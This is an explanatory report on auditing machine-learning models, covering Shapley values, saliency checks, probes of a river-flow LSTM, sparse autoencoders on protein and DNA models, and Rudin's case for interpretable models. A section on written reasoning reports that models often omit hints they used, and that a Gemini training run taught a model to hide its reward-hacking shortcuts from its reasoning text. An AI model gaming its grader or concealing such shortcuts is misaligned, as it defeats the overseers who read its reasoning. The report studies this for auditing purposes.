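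Saliency maps explain a model's output on an image. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the model's score. If a wildlife model labels a photograph "coyote" and the pixels with the largest effect are all in the bushes, the model may have learned to rely on the background, a kind of shortcut that Beery, Van Horn and Perona described.

### Shapley values for 12,738 plant species

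Environmental inputs are nearly always correlated, so ecologists constantly run into the problem of unknown inputs. In *MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability* (*Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, 2025), Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues point out that the usual software fills in unknown inputs with averages or with values from other plots. Filling in the average location, for example, moves the plot to a real place with different conditions.

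Their model, MaskSDM, can predict from a subset of the inputs without filling in the others. During training, the computer replaces a random selection of inputs with a marker for "missing", so the network learns to predict from whatever remains. To calculate v(S), the researchers hide every input outside S. They trained the model on 95,104 vegetation plots from around the world, with 61 numerical inputs and features from satellite images.

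The test compared MaskSDM with separate models, each trained on one of ten sets of inputs. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a plot where a species is present than to one where it is absent, so guessing scores 50%. With average temperature as the only input, the separate model scored 82.2% and MaskSDM 81.2%. A conventional model with the other inputs filled in from random plots scored 61.0%. Filling in the inputs therefore made temperature look far less informative on its own than it is, and such an error in v(S) carries over to the Shapley values.

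The team then divided MaskSDM's accuracy above chance, 42.6 percentage points, among six groups of inputs. Climate received 9.3 points, location 8.9 and soil 8.2. When they calculated a value for each input separately, longitude and latitude had the highest values, but together these came to only 3.6 points. Location's share of the credit fell from 21% to 8%, while climate's rose from 22% to more than half. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because Shapley's rule divides credit for shared information among the players, and climate counts as one player in the first calculation and as 19 in the second. Whoever chooses the groups can therefore change how important an input looks without changing the model.

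Maps of the values also suggested that being near water raised a site's predicted suitability for holm oak and lowered it for bilberry. Zbinden and colleagues treat such patterns as clues to possible ecological processes, not as evidence of causes.

The developer has to build masking into the training, so an auditor who receives a finished model trained without it has to fill in values instead.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

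A saliency map that highlights the animal may look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced image models' trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained models on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from models trained on the correct labels.

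When the weights were random, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. The maps that stayed the same also resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. In the Integrated Gradients map, a bird was still visible after much of the network had become random, so a person looking at the map would probably have accepted it, even though its positive and negative values had been scrambled.

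*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but doesn't prove that it is useless for every task.

Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it highlights, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes an early test of this kind in which several methods did about as well as random rankings, and later research that found the way the deleted areas are filled can distort the result. An auditor can't rely on a method's good reputation alone. Repeating the random-weights check on the model under audit is more informative, but it requires access to the weights.

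### Why tools disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one said they had often seen tools give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a tool treat a past bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan while another tool treated it as a reason to grant the loan. The team then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite tool, or didn't know what to do. An environmental official is unlikely to do better than these people, who worked with models for a living.

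Some of this disagreement arises because the tools explain different things. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates global temperature from a map of temperatures. When used to explain why the estimate was 15.4°C instead of 0°C, the tools highlighted the tropics and subtropics. When used to explain why 2022 was warmer than 1850–1880, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. Both explanations are reasonable, but a map of "important regions" could badly mislead a reader if it doesn't state the comparison.

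Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites Slack and colleagues (2020), who demonstrated attacks that make LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations.

### Checking explanations against known answers

Researchers can measure an explanation tool's errors if they already know how the model or the physical system works. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified, chaotic form of convection. They trained a small network to forecast the system and calculated from the equations how much each variable should matter under different definitions of importance. The seven explanation methods they tested fell into three families, and each family agreed best with the calculation that used its own definition.

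The network's forecasts were nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.9999. But the explanations from six of the seven methods tended to agree least with the physics in calm conditions, where the forecasts were most accurate. Small errors don't grow in calm conditions, so a network can learn the wrong relationships and still forecast well. This gives auditors reason to doubt that a high validation score means the model has learned the right relationships. The result comes from a system with only three variables, though, while real weather models have millions.

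*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) ran a similar check on a health model simple enough that its true ranking of inputs is known exactly. A version of SHAP that works on any model came close to that ranking but needed many samples. Its rank correlation with the true ranking (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME's correlation stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and about six of the ten inputs it ranked strongest were in the true top ten (an overlap score of 0.45). *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also found LIME unreliable at the settings it tested, but rated SHAP the least robust of three tools.

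Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that doesn't require a known answer. If an explanation describes a model accurately, adding up the effects it reports should recover the model's predictions on new cases. They tried this on 13 real datasets. SHAP did best when inputs were correlated, and partial dependence did slightly better when they were independent, as expected from the mathematics. They also deliberately damaged explanations to test whether existing quality scores would detect the damage. The damaged explanations got better scores on measures that reward short, simple explanations. A vendor could therefore quote a good quality score for a bad explanation without intending to deceive.

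### What a credit leaves out

An accurately calculated Shapley value can still leave a decision-maker's question unanswered. Suppose a model scores sites for a plant using only temperature. Its average output is 0.2, and its output for a 12°C site is 0.7. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the two, so temperature gets 0.5, whether the output rises or falls with temperature at 12°C. A planner therefore can't use that value to determine whether one more degree would help or harm the plant.

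*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Its theorem covers every method that is complete (its credits add up to the whole difference) and linear (it treats each input separately when the model does), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the class of possible models is moderately flexible, as neural networks are, someone who sees only the credits can't be sure of beating random guessing on whether raising an input raises the output, or whether small changes in the input affect the output at all. Even a credit of zero doesn't show that the model ignores an input.

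The theorem concerns the worst case, and the tools might do better on real networks, so the team also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the tools' output with the actual effects of changing the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data, but no method did so on images. LIME's relative success here doesn't contradict its poor results on the health model, because ranking inputs by overall importance is a different task from predicting the effect of a small change.

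Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the model's inputs and running it again. In one example, an auditor tests whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the auditor would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided that the output can't change too sharply. That many runs would be easy with a small habitat model but could be expensive with a large one billed per query.

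Correlated inputs also make rankings unreliable. If elevation and temperature are correlated, two models can be equally accurate even though one relies more on elevation and the other more on temperature. Any ranking that puts the two inputs in the same order for both models is wrong about one of them, so a ranking can be both stable and faithful only if it leaves them unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this and offers regulators a template for disclosing unstable rankings. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) reports that, in practice, retraining a forecasting model on slightly different data can noticeably change the order of its inputs, and that removing one input can shift its credit to another with no loss of accuracy.

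### Using explanations as leads

Supporters of these tools can accept most of this. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification. They have been useful in that role. In MaskSDM, for example, the direction that a slope faces received a Shapley value of zero. This surprised Zbinden and colleagues, who checked how they had extracted it from the elevation data. They found no mistake and suspect that the measurements are too noisy to help, but a coding error could have produced the same zero.

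Higgs and colleagues review some larger findings. One team traced the forecast errors of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to its starting conditions. The corrections they found cut ten-day errors by 86% and exposed biases in the widely used weather reconstruction that supplied those conditions. Another team compared GraphCast's sensitivities with those of a physics-based model and found that GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. The first team confirmed its tool's results with an improved forecast, and the second used the physics-based model.

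An auditor can work the same way. If longitude and latitude get high credit in a forest-mapping model, the model may be recognising places, as the central African biomass model did. Spatial cross-validation will show how much its accuracy depends on that. If a saliency map highlights the bushes, the auditor can paste the coyote onto another background and run the model again. The auditor can then conclude that a given change to an input alters this version's output in the cases tried. Neither the test nor the credit shows that the input affects the outcome in nature. For example, a solar model may rely heavily on temperature even if temperature isn't what changes the power output.

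A low Shapley credit is weaker evidence than a high one, because a developer who wants to show that a model ignores a forbidden input can lower its credit, for example by splitting the input into many correlated parts or choosing convenient comparison data. An auditor should therefore ask which version of the Shapley value was used, what the comparison data were, how the inputs were grouped and how many samples were taken, and should also ask for results from several retrained models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would instead replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models that can be understood without such tools.

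All of this assumes that the reader of the explanation understands the inputs. In the cocoa case, a Shapley analysis might show that the 17th and 40th of the 64 numbers did most to change the farm's classification from forest to other land. The exporter would still not know what those numbers represent. To find out, someone would have to study what the network that produced them had learned.

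## Can researchers read what a model has learned from its inner workings?

Researchers can read some of what a model has learned. By studying internal activity, they have found known physical and biological quantities inside several models, but these usually account for only a small part of what a model contains.

### Memory in a river-flow network

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, studied a neural network that forecasts river flow in 669 British catchments. A catchment is the land that drains to one river gauge. For each catchment, the network received a year of daily rain and snowfall, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (how much water the air could draw from wet ground), along with 21 fixed facts about terrain, climate, soil and land cover. It was trained only to predict the river's flow. The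 team wanted to know whether it had also learned to track soil moisture and lying snow, neither of which appeared in its training data.

Forecasting the flow requires some kind of memory, because snow that falls in January may not reach the river until March. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads the days in order and carries forward a list of numbers called the cell state, which in this network had 64 entries. Each day, the network updates every entry c:

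c[t] = f[t] × c[t−1] + i[t] × g[t]

Here g is new information from the day's weather, and i (the input gate) sets how much of it to add. The forget gate f sets how much of yesterday's value to keep. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the network calculates them afresh each day. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) gives the forget gate as

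f[t] = σ(Wx[t] + Uh[t−1] + b)

where x is the day's input, h is the network's output from the day before, and W, U and b are learned. If an entry's forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of a value remains after 100 days. At 0.5, only 0.1% remains after ten days. An LSTM can therefore hold a winter's snowfall in one entry and yesterday's shower in another.

The entries in an LSTM's memory have no labels, so researchers must work out what they represent. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) found a single entry that rose and fell with the amount of snow. But an LSTM can also spread one quantity over many entries or store it as the difference between two. A search through single entries would miss a quantity stored in either way.

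### Reading the memory with a probe

Lees and colleagues used a probe, a simple model trained to read a known quantity from another model's internal activity. They left the trained network unchanged, recorded its 64 entries for every catchment and day, and fitted a linear formula:

ŝ = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₆₄c₆₄ + b

The result ŝ is an estimate of soil moisture. The fitting procedure penalised large weights, which pushed the weights of uninformative entries towards zero. The same weights applied to all 669 catchments.

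The probe's estimates followed soil moisture closely. The median correlation was 0.85 for the top 7 centimetres of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest, which reaches almost three metres. For snow, the median was 0.84 across the 33 catchments where snow matters. The paper states that this corresponds to 84% of the variance, but the correct figure is about 71%.

A flexible enough probe can find patterns in almost anything, so the team ran two controls. In one, the probe estimated a catchment's soil moisture from the memory of a different catchment, and in the other, the team shifted the memory by 180 days. The table gives the correlations. Its baseline scores come from the control experiments and differ slightly from the medians above.

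| Soil depth | Correct memory | Another catchment's memory | Memory shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The wrong catchment's memory still works fairly well because British soils tend to get wet and dry out together. Using the right catchment adds only 0.14 to 0.16 to each correlation. Someone who saw the correlation of 0.90 without the 0.76 would probably overestimate how much the network had learned about individual catchments.

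The soil data were not direct measurements either, but came from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction in which a physics-based model calculates soil moisture from past weather. The median correlation fell to 0.64 with a satellite-based product as the target. The two products have a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so it is hard to say how much of that drop is due to the network.

A probe can also miss information that the model contains. When Lees and colleagues trained the snow probe on all 669 catchments, every weight went to zero because few catchments get much snow. The soil probe followed how wetness rose and fell in each catchment but not its average level. A small neural network used as a probe recovered the average much better. However, a more powerful probe is more likely to find a pattern by chance, and its weights are harder to interpret.

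### Why a successful probe doesn't prove use

Suppose a network has two internal values, c₁ and c₂. It calculates flow as 3c₁ and ignores c₂, which matches snow levels. A probe will predict snow from c₂ with a correlation of 1, even though deleting c₂ would not change any forecast.

Lees and colleagues argue that their network uses what it stores, because training shaped its memory solely to reduce errors in flow. That is plausible, but the correlations could also arise because any running total of recent rain minus evaporation will resemble soil moisture, and ERA5-Land derives its soil moisture from the weather too. The network could hold several such totals without combining them as a hydrologist would. Probing a copy of the network with scrambled weights would help show how much of the match comes from training.

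The same gap affects work on proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes. Some protein models have attention weights, which set how much the model draws on one position in the chain when it processes another. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of high-confidence attention weights link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. It adds that this doesn't prove the model relies on the protein's structure to make its predictions.

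The soil moisture and snow stores that the river study found in the network's memory are unlikely to explain why LSTMs often forecast flow more accurately than conventional hydrological models, which already include both. Lees and colleagues suggest that the unidentified part of the memory may reflect reservoirs or water withdrawals. If so, the LSTMs' advantage comes from the part of the network that researchers have not interpreted.

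### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. Sparse autoencoders instead look for patterns in the network's activity without a preset target. They address a problem called superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, so each unit responds to several unrelated things.

The method has four steps. Researchers run the model on many inputs and record the activity x of one layer. An encoder, which is a small network of its own, converts x into a much longer list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features:

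x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the layer's activity, and b is an offset. Finally, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds a penalty for every active feature, weighted by a value λ that the researchers choose. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list, whereas a sparse one makes the list longer but keeps most of its entries near zero.

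For example, suppose a layer with two units has activity (0.6, 0.8), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activity exactly from the first two directions, with feature values of 0.6 and 0.8, or from the third alone, with a value of 1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.14 with two features and 0.10 with one. The penalty on feature values therefore makes training favour the single feature, which a researcher has a better chance of naming.

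The λ penalty also slightly distorts the result. In this example, the loss is lowest when the third feature is 0.95 instead of 1, so the rebuilt activity is slightly too weak. A variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest features for each input.

### Features in protein and DNA models

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied sparse autoencoders to a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They expanded each layer's 320 units into 10,240 features, using the model's activity on five million proteins. To find out what the features represented, they compared where each one was active with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5. This score combines the share of the feature's activations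 that were correct with the share of the concept's examples it found.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original units. The gap is smaller as a proportion, about 25% of the features against 14% of the units. The range of concepts is better evidence that the method works, because the features matched 143 different concepts, including binding sites and the parts of enzymes that carry out reactions, while the units matched only 15.

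Simon and Zou scored features generously in one respect, by counting the protein regions a feature found rather than the amino acids. One feature was active at just two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It found 1.1% of the amino acids but 100% of the regions. Counting regions is fair if the aim is to recognise them, but the feature's label gives little information about the region beyond those two positions.

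Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a concept in the Swiss-Prot database. Some of the rest may represent biology that the database doesn't cover. Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to describe a sample of 1,200 features and then use its descriptions to predict how active each feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation with the real activity was 0.72. Predictions on new proteins do test the descriptions, though an auditor might still hesitate to rely on one opaque model's description of another.

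In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) used the TopK method on a larger version of ESM-2 and built a viewer called InterProt to inspect the results. Some features were surprisingly specific, with separate ones for the start of a helix, a common coil shape in proteins, and for helices buried inside the protein. Many others responded strongly to only one family of related proteins. One of these marked the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that can make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, but barely responded to similar helices elsewhere.

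Family features matter to an auditor because they suggest that the model works partly by recognising relatives of proteins in its training data. If so, it may be less accurate on a protein with no close relatives than on well-studied families. This would be similar to the problem with the biomass model that recognised places, but Adams and colleagues didn't test how accuracy varied with family.

Evo 2, the successor to the DNA model that researchers used to design viruses, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) reports features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, for sites where proteins attach to switch genes on or off, and for prophages, viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. The features came from the model's 26th layer, according to *Interpreting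 Evo 2* by Goodfire, the company that collaborated on this work.

The team labelled these features by starting from a concept and searching for a feature that matched it. Mukherjee, in *Contrastive feature search*, contrasts this approach with the usual one of picking a feature and asking what it means. Starting from concepts is efficient when a layer has thousands of features. But it has the same main limitation as a probe, which is that researchers find only the concepts they search for. It also gives no estimate of how many features remain unexplained.

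*Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* argues that biology is unusually well suited to testing these methods, because researchers can compare features with decades of laboratory results. Chatbot features have no such external reference. The reference data have gaps, though. One of Simon and Zou's features, which detects a pattern called a Nudix box, responded to a protein that Swiss-Prot didn't list as having one. Another database did list it, so the apparent mistake was a missing label in Swiss-Prot.

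### Changing a feature and watching the output

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers can change the feature in the middle of a calculation. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the feature's value and let the model finish. If only feature i changes, the layer's new activity is

x′ = x + (new fᵢ − old fᵢ)dᵢ

Simon and Zou tested this on glycine, an amino acid that appears at every third position in collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine near the start and a hidden amino acid three places later. Three of the model's features normally respond to such repeating glycines. When the team increased these features at the visible glycine only, the model gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position as well. For comparison, they increased three features that respond to any glycine, which affected only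 the position where they made the change.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because Simon and Zou caused the change and predicted where its effect would appear. They chose a very simple case because the right answer was easy to measure, and they say that steering more complex biological concepts remains difficult. Adams and colleagues increased family-specific features in ESM-2 and found that the resulting sequences changed least at the positions that evolution had preserved. That fits their interpretation of the features, but the test was less strict because many different changes to the sequence would have counted as a success.

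Researchers could test the river network in a similar way. To remove an amount δ of snow from its memory in early March, they would subtract δβ/‖β‖² from the cell state, where β is the list of the snow probe's weights. This lowers the probe's reading by exactly δ. If the forecast flow during the thaw then fell by about the amount of the missing meltwater, the network would almost certainly be using its record of the snow.

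A forecast that didn't change would be harder to interpret. Lees and colleagues trained their network with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and they note that this can lead a network to learn the same process in two places. Removing one copy might then have no effect on the forecast even though the network depends on snow. Large changes to a network can also create internal activity that no real input would produce, much like the 3,000-metre summit with a valley's temperature in a Shapley calculation, and the model's response to that activity may be irrelevant to its normal behaviour.

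### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

A feature can be readable even if it doesn't reflect anything the model learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model, no feature matched a biological concept in Swiss-Prot, which supports their main finding. But hundreds of features were still strongly associated with particular amino acids, because the input identifies each amino acid and shuffling the weights didn't erase that information. An auditor should ask for this control before accepting a feature as evidence of learning, especially if the feature represents something simple.

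The list of features also depends on the researchers' settings. Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they allowed fewer features to be active at once or made the list longer. The number varied between layers too. Two competent teams could therefore list different features for the same model, and neither list would be definitive.

Even a correctly named feature can miss cases it should cover. Adams and colleagues note that the TopK method may increase feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a general "helix" feature might not activate on beta-lactamase helices because a dedicated feature already represents them. Someone who used the general feature to detect helices would miss the ones in those proteins.

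*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested one of Evo 2's best-known features, its prophage feature, on a set of bacterial genomes. In some genomes the feature was active in the right regions and almost nowhere else, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The feature is clearly related to prophages, but the classifier is better at finding them, and taking the label "prophage feature" literally would lead to errors in some genomes.

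Results across many concepts are more favourable. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that autoencoder features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the model's raw activity in 42 of 55 evaluations on human DNA. The autoencoder brought no such improvement in the other 13, and an auditor may care about one of those.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used sparse autoencoders to study how a model predicts the heat resistance of nanobodies, small antibody fragments. Some of the model's features corresponded to known causes of stability, such as chemical bonds that hold the protein together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. According to the paper, working out what individual features mean still depends heavily on manual analysis by experts.

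### Can written reasoning serve as an audit trail?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easy way to audit a model that drafts environmental reviews. The model might write that it took a river's lowest flow from the gauge record and compared it with the proposed withdrawal. A reviewer could follow each step without knowing anything about probes or features.

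However, the written steps may leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions and identifying cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases on average. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a training mistake at Google shows that the problem can easily get worse.

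*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a good grade without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The share of the model's shortcuts that were missing from its written reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

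Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

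Even the starting figure of 11.2% is a problem for anyone who wants a complete record. Written reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it couldn't open the gauge record and guessed the flow, a reviewer has a good reason to reject the draft. Without such an admission, the reviewer still has to check the number against the gauge record. A log of the files the model opened would help, because the software around the model produces it, not the model itself.

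Some models can also control their reasoning text unusually well when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't yet exist. An auditor who plans to rely on written reasoning should therefore test this ability and ask the developer whether any training rewarded or penalised the text.

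### What an auditor could certify

In the cocoa case, an auditor could measure canopy cover at a few hundred sites and train a probe to predict it from the 64 numbers. If the probe also worked in regions it was not trained on, the auditor could certify that the numbers carry information about canopy cover in places like those. The auditor could then shift a square's numbers in the direction the probe associates with thinner canopy and check whether the mapping firm's program changed the square's classification from forest to other land. If it reliably did, and random shifts of the same size did not have the same effect, the auditor could certify that the program responds to canopy cover.

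This would help the customs officer but would not settle the exporter's case, because a neighbour's clearing could still have lowered the probe's estimate for the farm.

The auditor also couldn't certify that the program ignores everything it should, such as distance to the nearest road. Finding one legitimate reason for an output doesn't rule out illegitimate ones. The auditor can test specific suspicions one at a time, but a general guarantee would require an account of everything the model represents, and no such account exists even for the small version of ESM-2. For the same reason, failing to find a feature for toxins in a protein model wouldn't prove that the model can't design a toxin.

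The auditor would also have to refit the probe whenever Google retrained the network that produces the embeddings, because the 17th number might then represent something else.

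## Would simpler models do the job as well?

Shapley values, probes and sparse autoencoders are attempts to explain an existing black-box model. An agency could instead start with a model that people can read. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on the task, and for river flow the answer has changed since 2019.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that are interpretable by construction whenever a decision deeply affects people's lives. These models have a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules or a formula whose output can only rise when a certain input rises. Interpretability means different things in different fields, and Rudin accepts physical constraints as one way to achieve it.

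The argument starts from the idea that an explanation of a black box is a second model. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches only, say, 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. This criticism fits LIME better than it fits Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Rudin would call many such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

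Unreliable explanations alone don't rule out black boxes, though. If a black box saves many more lives than any readable model, an agency may reasonably accept it unexplained. Rudin's case therefore depends mostly on another premise, that interpretable models can be just as accurate. Rudin claims this mainly for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns for things like age or rainfall. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data.

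Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. With that many items, if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Experts designed COMPAS, which is simpler than a neural network, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it.

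The environmental example is BreezoMeter's air-quality forecast, which Google used during California's 2018 wildfires. It rated the air as good while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Rudin points out that the Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have been reliable. The case shows that secrecy can do harm, since outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong, but one failure is weak evidence of whether simple models are generally as accurate.

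Rudin suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify for use. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more expert time and much harder computation, that deep learning has large advantages with images, and that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful work.

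### River flow in 2019

Neural networks perform much better than readable models at river forecasting, even though Rudin's argument ought to hold there because the inputs are meaningful quantities such as rainfall and temperature.

*Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* made the comparison on CAMELS, a collection of American catchments with relatively little human interference. The researchers trained a single LSTM, the type of network that Lees and colleagues later probed for soil moisture, on 531 catchments together. Its inputs were daily weather and 27 fixed characteristics of each catchment. They trained it on data from October 1999 to September 2008 and tested it on the ten years before that. To avoid favouring their own model, they took the process-based models' results from other groups that had used the same weather data.

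Hydrologists score such models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is R² calculated from squared errors in river flow. A model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. On the 447 catchments that every model covered, the averaged predictions of eight trained copies of the network had a median NSE of 0.74. Two process-based models tuned for the whole country at once, mHM and VIC, had medians of 0.53 and 0.31. The network scored zero or below in one catchment, mHM in 29 and VIC in 41. For a single river, raising NSE from 0.53 to 0.74 cuts the mean squared error by about 45%.

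Process-based models usually do better when hydrologists tune them to one river at a time, but the network beat those tuned models too. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, tested LSTMs only on catchments that had supplied no training data and still obtained a median score of 0.69. SAC-SMA, a conventional model tuned on 15 years of each river's own records, reached 0.64, and the US National Water Model reached 0.58. Better inputs didn't close the gap. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) reports that, with three weather datasets, an LSTM ensemble scored 0.821 and SAC-SMA 0.705.

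The network that scored 0.74 was already a compromise between performance and readability. Its designers made this "entity-aware" LSTM process the fixed facts about a catchment separately from the weather, so that they could inspect which parts of the network each catchment used. An ordinary LSTM scored 0.76 across the same 531 catchments.

### A process-based model catches up

*From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) describes a readable model that often does the job as well as a neural network. In 2019, a company selling a neural network forecast could still have told a regulator, with good evidence, that no readable model did as well.

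The model, CaRT⁺, tracks water through 11 stores, including snow, the root zone and groundwater, using explicit equations for the flows between them. Xia began with a simpler model that had 11 parameters per catchment, looked for systematic errors and added a process from the literature to correct each one. For example, Costa Beck, an English stream, carries more water than falls on its catchment, because groundwater reaches it from outside. Including equations for exchange across the catchment boundary raised the model's NSE there from −4.2 to 0.33. The finished model has 35 parameters per catchment.

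Xia tested it on flows from 2011 to 2019 against two LSTMs, a conventional model called HBV, and a hybrid of HBV and a neural network. The table shows median NSE for single models. The last column covers American catchments that Xia kept out of training.

| Model | Britain (602 catchments) | US (593) | Australia (505) | US, unseen (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 | 0.632 |
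| Hybrid HBV | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.748 | 0.677 |
| CaRT⁺ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 | 0.674 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.719 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.722 |

The Australian result is especially useful because Xia added that continent only after settling the model's structure. The neural networks still led when three trained copies of each model were averaged, with the best LSTM ensemble ahead by 0.010 to 0.012 on all three continents.

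This supports Rudin's premise. All the assumptions behind CaRT⁺ came from earlier work, some of it from the 1930s, so the gap in 2019 reflected what hydrologists had built so far, not a limit on readable models. But a rule allowing black boxes only where no interpretable model matches them would have given different answers in 2019 and 2026. Nobody can prove that a better readable model doesn't exist, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to look for one.

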